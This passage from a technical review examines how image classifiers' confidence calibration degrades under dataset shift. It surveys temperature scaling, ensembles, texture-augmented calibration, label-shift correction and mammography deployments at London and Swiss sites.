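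The best method on nearly familiar images was not always the best on strongly shifted ones. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (2.2 points against 3.1) but a much higher ECE at the upper quartile (18.0 against 11.0). On a dataset of online advertisements, where the researchers simulated shift by replacing some input values at random, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7 to 11.3 points. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually lead to better calibration under shift.

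The tests also included data from classes absent from training. One mixed DNA sequences from 10 known classes of bacteria with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Ensembles again did best, but even they were right on fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence.

### Comparing methods and comparing architectures

In the 2021 survey by Minderer and colleagues, by contrast, the model families that were best calibrated on ImageNet were also the best calibrated on shifted images. The two findings are compatible because, as Minderer and colleagues point out, Ovadia and colleagues kept the architecture fixed on each dataset and varied the method for producing confidences, while the survey compared architectures.

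The difference probably arises because a temperature corrects the average error in confidence on one set of images, and that error changes when the images do. Differences between architectures that remain after temperature scaling must have another source, such as how well each model handles hard images, and this may carry over to new data. The underconfident models that Hekler and colleagues tested are exceptions to the agreement across architectures, since they were poorly calibrated on ImageNet and became better calibrated under shift.

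### New subtypes of familiar categories

Corruption degrades photographs, but a shift can also introduce objects that are new to the classifier in photographs that look normal. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise 25 broad ImageNet categories, such as dog, bird and fungus, using photographs of 383 subtypes, then tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. A dog of an unfamiliar breed is still a dog, so the correct category was always one the networks had learned.

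They ran the same kind of test on three other large datasets. Two came from BREEDS, a benchmark that groups some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broad categories, with two subtypes of each for training and two for testing. The third was iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things. The networks classified these photographs by biological order, and the researchers held out half of the species in each of 25 orders from training. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with accuracy and confidence in percent and ECE in percentage points.

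| Dataset | Accuracy: seen | Accuracy: new | Confidence: seen | Confidence: new | ECE: seen | ECE: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 | 60.7 | 93.4 | 82.3 | 2.5 | 21.7 |
| BREEDS, living things | 89.2 | 56.8 | 93.4 | 84.4 | 4.5 | 27.6 |
| BREEDS, objects | 84.0 | 45.3 | 88.1 | 71.8 | 4.4 | 26.5 |
| iNaturalist, 25 orders | 76.2 | 63.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 | 10.3 | 19.3 |

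On the 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by only 11, so a nearly calibrated network became overconfident by more than 20 points. Other differences between the photographs of seen and new subtypes can't be the main explanation. Such differences are possible here because the new subtypes come from outside the competition's 1,000 classes, but in BREEDS both the seen and the new subtypes come from those classes, and the effect is equally large.

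All five architectures in the study became much more overconfident on new subtypes. The vision transformer was the worst on the 25 ImageNet categories, where its ECE rose from 8.4 to 33.8 points. Vision transformers were among the best calibrated models in the 2021 survey, but those were pretrained on much larger image collections. Su and colleagues trained theirs from random weights on fewer than half a million images.

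#### The comparison with corrupted images

Calibration usually gets worse when accuracy falls, so the lower accuracy alone might have explained the overconfidence on new subtypes. To test this, Su and colleagues applied the 15 standard ImageNet-C corruptions, at all five severities, to the test images of seen subtypes. They then estimated how much each corruption lowered confidence when it reduced accuracy by as much as the new subtypes did. For example, if new subtypes lowered accuracy by 30 points, and a blur lowered it by 25 points at severity 3 and 35 points at severity 4, they would use the midpoint between the confidence losses at those two severities. They averaged these estimates over every corruption whose accuracy loss could be matched.

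On the 25 ImageNet categories, corruption lowered ResNet-50's confidence by 18.6 points, and new subtypes lowered it by 10.8. Averaged over the four datasets, the drops were 17.3 and 9.9 points. Corruption increased the network's overconfidence on ImageNet by about 12 points, but new subtypes increased it by about 19. The averages for three of the datasets cover 11 to 14 kinds of corruption each. The iNaturalist average covers only three, because most corruptions reduced accuracy more than the new species did, even at the lowest severity.

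#### Big cats and dogs

The averages don't show how much the categories differ. The network was trained on three subtypes of "big cat", and its accuracy fell from 96% on those to 5% on new ones, while its ECE rose from 2 points to 81. Some of these errors may be confusions with "cat", which is also one of the 25 categories. For "dog", which had 117 subtypes in training, accuracy fell only from 99% to 96%, and the ECE was still just 2 points.

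In general, the fewer subtypes a category had in training, the more overconfident the network was on new ones. Categories with more subtypes usually have more training images too, so either could explain the pattern. Su and colleagues separated the two by training networks on one to four subtypes per category while keeping the number of images per category the same. The ECE was 30.6 points higher on new subtypes than on seen ones when networks were trained on one subtype per category, and 22.6 points higher when they were trained on four. More varied training images therefore reduce the problem even when the number of images stays the same, although most of the gap remained with four subtypes.

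#### What temperature scaling can and cannot correct

A temperature fitted on seen subtypes lowered ResNet-50's ECE from 2.5 to 1.4 points on other images of those subtypes, but only from 21.7 to 17.8 points on new subtypes. Someone who checked the classifier only on seen subtypes would have thought it almost perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling helped more on iNaturalist, where it lowered the ECE on new species from 19.3 to 8.3 points. Vector scaling, which has more parameters, did slightly better than temperature scaling on new ImageNet subtypes (16.6 points) but worse on the other three datasets.

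To test whether any temperature would work on the new subtypes, the researchers also fitted one using the new subtypes' labels, which a user would not have. This temperature was between about 2 and 3, compared with 1.2 to 1.7 for the one fitted on seen subtypes. It reduced the ECE on new subtypes to between 2 and 5 points but raised the ECE on seen subtypes to about 10. A system that receives both kinds of image would therefore have to distinguish them to apply the right temperature, and low confidence is a poor way to do so. A confidence threshold that flagged 5% of the images of seen subtypes flagged only 12% to 16% of the images of new ones on the three ImageNet-based datasets and 6% on iNaturalist.

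Even the better temperature would not have fixed the ranking of answers by confidence. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 93% of the time on seen ImageNet subtypes and 78% of the time on new ones. Suppose a wrong answer has 90% confidence and a right one has 80%. Rescaling that preserves the order of confidences might change these to 70% and 60%, but the wrong answer would still rank higher. Such rescaling can make average confidence match average accuracy without making it easier to pick out the mistakes by their confidence.

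Su and colleagues treat temperature scaling as a function of this kind. This is exactly true with two classes but only approximately true with 25, because the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Two images can therefore swap places in the confidence ranking. Still, a single temperature fitted to the average doesn't indicate which individual answers are wrong.

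The worse ranking matters to anyone who lets a classifier answer only when it is confident. Su and colleagues calculated the error rate among the most confident answers and averaged it over every possible cut-off, from the top few answers to all of them. This average was 1.1% on seen ImageNet subtypes and 19.6% on new ones. Some of the increase comes from lower accuracy, since even a perfect ranking would give about 9% at the 60.7% accuracy on new subtypes. The other 10 or so points come from wrong answers that rank above right ones.

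#### How much depends on training from scratch

All of these networks started from random weights, which is unusual in practice. In a separate test, Su and colleagues took a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, kept its weights fixed and trained only a new output layer for the 25 categories. The gap in ECE between seen and new subtypes shrank from 19.2 to 12.8 points. Accuracy on the new subtypes fell by almost as much as before, but confidence fell by 14.5 points instead of 11.2.

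Pretraining also nearly removed the difference between new subtypes and corruption. The pretrained network's confidence fell 52% as much as its accuracy on new subtypes and 56% as much on corrupted images. So the strong contrast seems specific to networks trained from scratch, while overconfidence on new subtypes is more general.

More pretraining might shrink the gap further, since starting from foundation models improved calibration under shift in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. But a very broad set of pretraining images probably includes many of the subtypes in such a test, so they would no longer be new to the model. The main results come from one training run per network, though a second run with different starting weights gave similar gaps.

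### Clouds over satellite images

Pretraining on images from the right field does not necessarily help. *Beyond Accuracy*, the 2026 satellite-image study by Nils Lehmann and colleagues, compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs and a baseline network with random filters. The researchers froze each network's weights and trained a new last layer for each of four classification datasets. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images.

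On clear images the two groups were almost the same, with average accuracies of about 84% to 85% and ECEs of 3 to 4 points. At the third of five levels of cloud, average accuracy over all 16 networks fell to 34%. Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clear images, did nothing to help:

| Pretraining | ECE on clear images | ECE under cloud | ECE under cloud after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
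| Satellite or aerial images | 3.4 | 40.0 | 40.3 |
| Ordinary photographs | 3.8 | 24.1 | 25.1 |

The networks pretrained on satellite images had a higher average ECE for every corruption and at every severity. Their internal activations also changed less when clouds, noise or blur were added to the image, although their accuracy fell just as much. The researchers suggest that the last layer's confidence stays high because its inputs hardly change. This would resemble Su and colleagues' result on new subtypes, where accuracy dropped but confidence barely changed. But the evidence is a correlation across 15 networks that also differ in architecture, size and training. One of them, Panopticon, was the least overconfident on the researchers' measure even though its activations changed little.

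The study also limits how far we can generalise from Minderer and colleagues' findings. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 networks by ECE on clear images and again under cloud. The two rankings scored 0.07 on a measure that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Calibration on clear images would therefore have been almost no help in choosing the best calibrated network for cloudy images, even though this comparison was between architectures.

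Two other methods did little better. An ensemble of five last layers lowered the ECE for some networks but left most of the error. This was a weaker test of ensembles than the one from 2019, because all five members shared the same pretrained network and differed only in the last layer. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents uncertainty about the function it is fitting, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images, from about 3.6 to 10.8 points. Withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy on clear images, but hardly at all under the most severe corruption.

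The clouds were synthetic, and real ones might affect the networks differently. Training the whole network for each task, instead of only the last layer, could also change the results.

### Labelling every pixel

In image segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, for example to separate road from pavement in the view from a car. Each pixel gets its own confidence, so the same definition of ECE applies. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues tested networks trained on Cityscapes, which shows European streets by day in mostly good weather. One test set came from Indian cities, and another showed streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness.

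In bad weather, segmentation error roughly doubled for newer networks and tripled for older ResNet-based ones. The newer networks were no better calibrated, although Minderer and colleagues had found that accuracy and calibration tend to go together under shift. Every network's ECE in bad weather was around 20 points, similar to what Su and colleagues found for new subtypes. That is about forty times the ECE of the best calibrated network on Cityscapes, partly because ECE there was at most about 2 points for any network.

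A temperature fitted on Cityscapes made little difference in bad weather. Local temperature scaling, which trains a small network to choose a temperature for each pixel from the image and the logits, did better. Trained only on Cityscapes, it greatly lowered the ECE in bad weather, and for some networks it beat a single temperature fitted on bad-weather images. On ImageNet, Zhan and Shen found almost no benefit from a separate temperature for each image, but their version didn't use the image itself and they tested it only on familiar data. De Jorge and colleagues found that the image mattered more than the logits for calibration on new kinds of scene, and that the logits mattered more on Cityscapes.

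In more recent work, good calibration on clear images still doesn't guarantee good calibration on degraded ones. In *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026), the best-calibrated method on ordinary Cityscapes images was worse calibrated than the unmodified model in at least one test with rain or fog. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) reports that ensembles segmented corrupted street scenes more accurately but did not reliably fix calibration.

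The same paper shows that recalibration functions that can change the predicted class can make predictions worse. Under strong corruption, one such function changed the class of 11% of pixels and scored 57.7 out of 100 for overlap with the correct segmentation. Another function, which kept every predicted class the same, scored 68.2 and improved most measures of calibration.

### Images chosen by an adversary

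In all of these tests, the shift did not depend on the classifier being tested. An adversary can instead search for small changes to an image that most harm a particular classifier. Most research on such attacks is about changing the predicted class, but attackers can also target confidence. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studied attacks that make a classifier badly miscalibrated without changing any of its answers. Some of these attacks raised confidence and others lowered it, and the study covered attackers with and without access to the model's internals.

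Such an attack leaves accuracy unchanged, so someone who monitored only accuracy would not notice it. An attacker could use it to hide wrong answers from a doctor who reviews only low-confidence scans, or to flood that doctor with correctly classified ones. Obadinma and colleagues tested many existing defences and recalibration methods, including some of their own, and found that significant weaknesses remained.

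ECE measured on ordinary test images does not show how bad calibration could become under attack. In *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) derived a formula for the worst Brier score that an attack could cause and a method for approximating the worst ECE. They also found that training a classifier on images altered by calibration attacks can improve its calibration. These worst-case values apply only to the type and size of change that the calculation assumes, so they would not cover a new subtype of big cat or a street in the snow.

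## Experiments that try to keep classifiers calibrated under shift

Researchers have proposed many ways to keep a classifier calibrated when its images change. The methods differ most in the data they need. Some need nothing from the new setting, and some use photographs unrelated to the task. Others need unlabelled images from the new setting, a few labels from it, or labelled images from several earlier settings.

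### Methods that need nothing from the new setting

Density-aware calibration, which Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, gives each image its own temperature according to how far it is from the training images. Every layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers. For each of several layers $l$, the method compares the new image's list with those of 1% of the ImageNet training images and records the distance $s_l$ to the tenth closest. The temperature is then

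$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l.$$

The weights $w_l$ can't be negative, so a greater distance can only lower confidence. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a confidence of 79% for a typical image with a temperature of 1.2, and 63% for an unusual one with a temperature of 2. The researchers fit the weights on ordinary calibration images and then apply an existing method, such as temperature scaling, to the result.

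The table shows the ECE in percentage points, averaged over clean ImageNet images and all five severities of corruption.

| Network | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Density-aware, then temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| DenseNet-169 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| BiT | 11.7 | 7.2 | 4.4 |
| ResNeXt-WSL | 15.4 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| Xception | 30.5 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Vision transformer | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

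The gains from density-aware calibration range from large to none. For the vision transformer, it only undid the harm from temperature scaling. The fitted weights concentrated on a few earlier layers and never on the logits, so the logits seem to leave out information useful for calibration. But the method learns these weights from fairly small differences in distance among ordinary photographs, so it has to extrapolate to images that are much farther away, and that can fail.

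Frequency-aware gradient rectification changes the training instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, argue that networks become overconfident on shifted images because they rely on fine patterns that vary with the camera or the weather. In each pass through the data, their method removes fine detail from a share of the training images, much as heavy JPEG compression does. This makes the network underconfident on ordinary images, so each training step also calculates how it would affect a smoothed version of ECE on the unfiltered images. Let $g_m$ be the gradient of the main loss and $g_c$ the gradient of this calibration error. If the two conflict, meaning that $g_m \cdot g_c$ is negative, the method uses

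$$g = g_m - \frac{g_m \cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c \rVert^2}\, g_c.$$

To a first approximation, this removes the part of the step that would have raised the calibration error. On CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.5 points on familiar images and 9.8 on corrupted ones. Adding the gradient correction lowered these to 0.7 and 6.8.

Temperature scaling can remove much of the method's advantage over ordinary training. On Office-Home, a collection with four visually different kinds of picture, the researchers trained on three kinds and tested on the fourth. Ordinary training had an ECE of 36.5 points and their method 20.4, but temperature scaling reduced these to 15.1 and 13.9. On a corrupted, reduced version of ImageNet, temperature scaling increased the advantage. It raised the ECE of an ordinary DenseNet from 25.8 to 36.2 points and lowered that of their network from 12.4 to 11.2.

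### Adding images that have nothing to do with the task

Energy-based calibration also gives each image its own temperature, but calculates it from the logits alone. Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, use a quantity called the free energy:

$$F = -\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

For logits of 4, 2 and 1, the energy is about −4.2. Adding 10 to every logit lowers it to −14.2 but leaves the probabilities the same, so the energy contains information that the softmax discards. It tends to be lower for right answers than for wrong ones, and lower for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

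For ImageNet, Kim and Kwon combined 12,500 validation images with 3,500 close-up photographs of textures, and counted every answer on a texture as wrong. They fitted one bell curve to the energies of the right answers and another to the energies of the wrong ones. If $P_r(F)$ and $P_w(F)$ are the heights of the two curves at an image's energy, its temperature is

$$T = T_0 - \theta_1 P_r(F) + \theta_2 P_w(F),$$

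where $T_0$ comes from ordinary temperature scaling. They chose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ to minimise the Brier score on the combined set.

On clean and corrupted ImageNet images together, this method gave a DenseNet-201 an average ECE of 4.9 points, compared with 5.5 for temperature scaling, and a ResNet-18 an average of 5.3, compared with 5.6. The improvement was much larger on CIFAR-10, where a DenseNet-201's ECE fell from 9.3 to 4.5. Adding density-aware calibration to the method raised the ECE on corrupted ImageNet images from 5.0 to 5.7.

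Temperature scaling had no texture images in this comparison, so the gains could have come from the textures and not from the energy.

### An independent comparison on eight tasks

The experiments in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Mélanie Roschewitz and colleagues, can separate the two. The researchers were not promoting a method of their own, and they tested on changes that occur in practice instead of synthetic corruptions:

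| Images | Classes | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17 | Subtypes |
| Living things and objects | 30 | Subtypes |
| Wildlife photographs from automatic cameras | 182 | Locations and class frequencies |
| Photographs of objects | 345 | Test images are clip art, infographics, paintings, drawings or sketches |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospitals, which stain slides differently |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanners, patients and share who are ill |
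| Photographs of the retina | 5 | Equipment, countries and class frequencies |
| Mammograms, graded by breast density | 4 | Scanners |

For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights and fine-tuned four foundation models, or five for the medical tasks. They did this with each of five losses: cross-entropy, label smoothing, entropy regularisation, focal loss, and label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation. They then applied ten post-hoc methods to the resulting 420 models.

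One of the ten was plain temperature scaling with texture images added to the calibration set. The researchers gave each texture a target of equal probability for every class, then fitted the temperature as usual. They used about one texture for every ten calibration images, which gave a good balance between calibration on familiar and shifted data on most tasks.

On all eight tasks, the methods that used textures were the best calibrated under shift. Textures helped even on X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like them. Temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as energy-based calibration, and the differences among the methods that used textures were not statistically significant. The textures therefore seem to account for most of the benefit of energy-based calibration.

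Density-aware calibration clearly helped on mammograms, had little effect on chest X-rays and the two tasks with new subtypes, and made some methods worse on tissue slides. Its gains on corrupted ImageNet images are therefore a poor guide to how well it will work when there is a real change of hospital or equipment.

After recalibration, no training loss was consistently better than cross-entropy. Without recalibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and it halved the ECE of ordinary training on the two tasks with new subtypes. Neither method did this consistently on its own. The combination is useful to someone who can't recalibrate, for example because they have no spare labelled images.

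Fine-tuned foundation models kept their advantage over models trained from random weights with every recalibration method. A comparison between two vision transformers of the same size, only one of them pretrained, suggests that the advantage comes from pretraining rather than model size. Textures improved the foundation models too. Temperature scaling with textures had the best average of familiar and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

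#### Why textures help, and when they do harm

An example with two classes shows how unrelated images can improve calibration. Suppose a classifier gives the same logits, apart from their order, to every image, and is right on 900 of 1,000 calibration images. Temperature scaling sets its confidence to 90%. Now add 100 textures, each with a target of 50% for either class. The best confidence becomes the average target:

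$$\frac{900 \times 1 + 100 \times 0 + 100 \times 0.5}{1{,}100} = 0.86.$$

If a shift lowers accuracy to 80%, the classifier is overconfident by 6 points instead of 10. The textures don't need to resemble the shifted images, because their only effect is to raise the temperature.

The lower confidence makes calibration worse when the shift is mild or absent. The classifier in the example was calibrated on familiar images but is now underconfident on them by 4 points. If a shift lowers its accuracy only to 89%, the lower confidence increases its calibration error from 1 point to nearly 3. The error would also grow on images that are easier than the calibration images, or for a classifier that is still underconfident on the new images after recalibration.

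Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks, where the methods that were best calibrated under shift were sometimes much worse on familiar images. Minderer and colleagues found something similar with EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, whose low confidence matched its accuracy on heavily corrupted images but not on clean ones. A user who adds textures is assuming that the new images will be harder than the old ones. They usually are, but the number of textures determines how large a drop in accuracy the classifier's confidence allows for.

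#### Ensembles need a different treatment

The researchers also combined their models into ensembles of three, which were better calibrated under shift than their members, regardless of the recalibration method. Under shift, applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave a lower ECE on every task than applying it to the average. On familiar images, scaling the average gave a lower ECE on five tasks, which fits Rahaman and Thiery's advice to calibrate the ensemble itself.

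Adding textures often made ensembles less well calibrated, even under shift. This is probably because an ensemble of calibrated members is already somewhat underconfident on familiar images, which offsets part of the overconfidence that a shift produces. Adding textures can make that underconfidence too large, while recalibrating after averaging removes it. The best results came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, each with its own ordinary temperature.

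### Using unlabelled images from the new setting

A fixed temperature applies the same correction to confidence whether the new images are hard or easy. Unlabelled images from the new setting can help adjust that correction. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble*, by Zou, Deng and Zheng, fits two recalibration functions and mixes them.

They fit the first on 25,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images. For the second, they keep all the images in this set that the classifier got wrong and only a few that it got right, so that wrong answers outnumber right ones by ten to one. For their ResNet-152, this leaves 5,885 images, with an accuracy of about 9%. The classifier's average confidence on the new images, divided by its average confidence on the calibration images, gives the weight $\alpha$. The final logits are

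$$z = \alpha\, z_{\text{easy}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{hard}}.$$

With temperature scaling, this means taking a weighted average of the numbers by which the two functions multiply the logits. Suppose the multiplier is 0.8 for the easy set and 0.2 for the hard set, and average confidence falls from 80% on the calibration images to 64% on the new ones. Then $\alpha$ is $64/80 = 0.8$, and the averaged multiplier is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. This is a temperature of about 1.5, compared with 1.25 for the easy set alone.

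The table gives the ECE of the ResNet-152 in percentage points.

| Test images | No recalibration | Temperature scaling | Temperature scaling, adaptive | Splines | Splines, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 17.9 | 10.5 | 6.7 | 13.1 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.6 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 | 45.4 | 31.1 |

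The adaptive method largely avoids the trade-off, since the ECE on ordinary validation images stayed at 2.0 points for temperature scaling and 0.9 for splines. An earlier method that adds noise to the calibration images raised these figures to 5.8 and 8.2. The adaptive method also worked on synthetic shift. On the most severe corruptions, it lowered the ECE of splines on a ResNet-50 from 11.5 to 4.8 points, compared with 8.8 for a deep ensemble. The method doesn't need many new images at once, since batches of 64 gave nearly the same results as the full test sets.

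The method's weakness is that $\alpha$ depends on the classifier's confidence, which may hardly fall when accuracy does. On Su and colleagues' new subtypes, a ResNet-50's confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. This would give an $\alpha$ of 0.88, whereas corruption that reduced accuracy by the same amount would give about 0.80. The method would therefore make a smaller correction for new subtypes, even though the classifier was more overconfident on them. Zou and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with adversarial attacks.

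Dong and colleagues train on labelled old images and unlabelled new ones. They add a second output layer, trained on the old labels, that estimates the true class probabilities for each image. They penalise any difference between the average estimates for old and new images to which the classifier gives the same confidence. This avoids the very large weights that importance weighting can produce, and it can be applied to all the class probabilities as well as the top one. But the second layer has no labels for the new images, so if it makes the same mistakes on them as the classifier, the penalty can be small even when the classifier is badly miscalibrated.

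#### Correcting for new class frequencies

Unlabelled images are more useful when only the class frequencies have changed. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) divides the problem into detecting the change, estimating the new frequencies and correcting the predictions. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) shows that the best correction is to recalibrate the classifier on the old data and then adjust the result for the new frequencies.

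A common way to estimate the frequencies is to start from the old ones, correct every prediction with them, take the average prediction as the new estimate, and repeat. In the earlier example of the second hospital, 26% of patients have a shadow on their scan, and the model gives an 80% probability of illness with a shadow and 20% without. Starting from the old frequency of 50%, the average prediction is

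$$0.26 \times 0.8 + 0.74 \times 0.2 = 0.36.$$

Correcting the predictions for a frequency of 36% lowers their average to 27%, and further rounds bring it down to the true value of 10%.

The same example shows why the classifier has to be calibrated first. If it were overconfident and gave probabilities of 95% and 5% instead, the procedure would settle at 23%, more than twice the true share. With a calibrated classifier, correcting with estimated frequencies can work almost as well as correcting with the exact ones. Both gave nearly perfect calibration in a two-class simulation in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, where the frequencies changed from 50% each to 20% and 80%. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients, and the procedure would wrongly treat those differences as a change in frequencies.

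### Learning from several labelled settings

A hospital group may have labelled scans from twenty hospitals and want to use its classifier in a twenty-first. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, use the differences between the known settings to predict the right temperature for a new one. They first fit a separate temperature for each setting. They then fit a linear regression that predicts the temperature of each image's setting from the network's activations in the layer before the logits. The regression gives each new image its own temperature, so nobody has to say which setting the image resembles.

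They compared this with a single temperature fitted on the combined data. The table gives the average ECE in percentage points on settings that neither method used for fitting.

| Images | Network | No recalibration | One temperature | Predicted temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Corrupted ImageNet | Vision transformer | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Cells under a microscope | ResNeXt-50 | 20.7 | 11.8 | 5.1 |
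| Landmarks | Vision transformer | 11.0 | 9.7 | 9.0 |

The microscope images come from different runs of an experiment, so the shift is real. The method more than halved the error using only four labelled runs, although the gains were small for both vision transformers. The regression can only help if the new setting resembles the known ones in ways that the activations reflect, and a twenty-first hospital with a new type of scanner might not. Roschewitz and colleagues called the need for several suitable settings highly impractical and left the method out of their comparison.

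### Do these methods beat simple ones on real shifts?

Several of these methods beat plain temperature scaling on both synthetic and real shifts. But no specialised method that works without labelled images from other settings has a clear advantage over adding textures, training an ensemble or starting from a foundation model. Energy-based calibration only matched temperature scaling with textures, and density-aware calibration was inconsistent on real shifts. The adaptive mixture is the most promising exception because it improved calibration on sketches and renditions with almost no loss on familiar images. However, all of its results come from its developers, who did not compare it with adding textures.

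### What a few hundred labels can do

Labels from the new setting remove much of the guesswork. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 90% on new images, which its owner can calculate without labels. The owner labels 400 of these images, chosen at random, and finds that the classifier is right on 280 of them, or 70%. The standard error of this accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{400}} = 0.023,$$

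or 2.3 points. The classifier is therefore overconfident by 20 points, give or take about 4.5. Lowering its average confidence to 70% would typically leave an average error of about 2 points. With 100 labels the standard error would be 4.6 points, and bringing it down to 1 point would take 2,100. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the satellite-image study, 400 labelled cloudy images would have been more than enough to reveal the overconfidence that remained after calibration on clear ones.

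A few hundred labels aren't enough to measure much beyond the average. If 400 images are split into ten equal bins, each bin has only 40, and the accuracy of a bin at 70% confidence has a standard error of 7 points. If every bin had a confidence close to 70%, a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of nearly 6 points from chance alone. It makes sense to fit a single temperature to so few images, but not a flexible function such as vector scaling, which failed badly when Zhao and colleagues fitted it on 500 images.

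Programs that distinguish real photographs from AI-generated ones can favour one answer too much on images from a new source. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) corrects this by adding a constant to the detector's logit, chosen to give the highest accuracy on a small labelled sample from the new source. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the detector's answers. Because the constant is chosen for accuracy, it corrects the boundary between the two answers but does not ensure that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

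The labelled images also have to represent the images the classifier will later classify. The temperature that Su and colleagues fitted with labels from new subtypes suited those subtypes but not the ones the network was trained on. Fitting to a sample from the actual mixture of old and new images would give a temperature between the two, and the best temperature would change whenever the mixture did.

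## Observations of prediction systems in use

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had a label for every test image. A hospital that uses a classifier on new patients may wait weeks or years for labels, some never arrive, and the classifier's output can affect which ones the hospital collects. The best documented cases are medical, but few of them concern image classifiers that give probabilities. Two of the cases below involve programs that score mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Most of the others involve risk models, which use health records to estimate a patient's chance of some outcome.

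### Mammograms at twelve London sites

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran Google's mammography system at 12 National Health Service sites in the winter of 2023–24 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*). The system processed 9,266 examinations without affecting anyone's care. A threshold on the score determined which women the system would have recalled for more tests.

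The researchers had set the threshold on images from about 2016. After two weeks, the system was recalling 11.3% of women at one of the two screening services and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. They raised the threshold, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%, compared with 4.7% for the human reader at both services. They had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of the human reader, so one correction was not enough at the second service.

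The system ranked cases as well on the new images as on the old. Its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen breast with cancer gets a higher score than one without, was 0.98 on both. AUC can't detect this kind of problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, which can stay the same when they all rise.

Kelly and colleagues name several likely causes but can't separate them with the data. In their older images, the system recalled 10.9% of women examined on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those examined on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective since 2016, and the mix of patients had changed.

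The researchers relied on the recall rate because the women's follow-up results were not yet available. Even complete results would have included few cancers, because the study covered only 3,678 women before the threshold changed. At the study's overall cancer rate, screening would have found cancer in about 29 of them. The researchers also note that the scores were not perfectly calibrated as probabilities of disease, and suggest that a recalibration function might make it easier to set thresholds at different sites.

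### One threshold on three scanners

Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied a commercial program to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three models of scanner. The program, which was not used in the original readings, scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers first chose the best single threshold, 23, and then the best threshold for each scanner.

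| Scanner | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Cancers flagged at 23 | Scanner's own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Cancers flagged at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 8.4% | 77.1% |

About 6 in 1,000 women had cancer in each of the Siemens and Philips groups, although the Philips scores were much lower. A single formula for converting scores to probabilities would therefore be miscalibrated on at least one of the scanners.

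Scanner-specific thresholds reduced the share of mammograms flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and caught slightly more cancers. The program still did poorly on the Philips scanner, and Blum and colleagues suggest that some scanners may be unsuitable for it. The developer had trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic scanners. The Philips figures come from only 35 cancers, so the true share of cancers flagged at a threshold of 23 could be anywhere from 48% to 81%. The scanner-specific results also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations.

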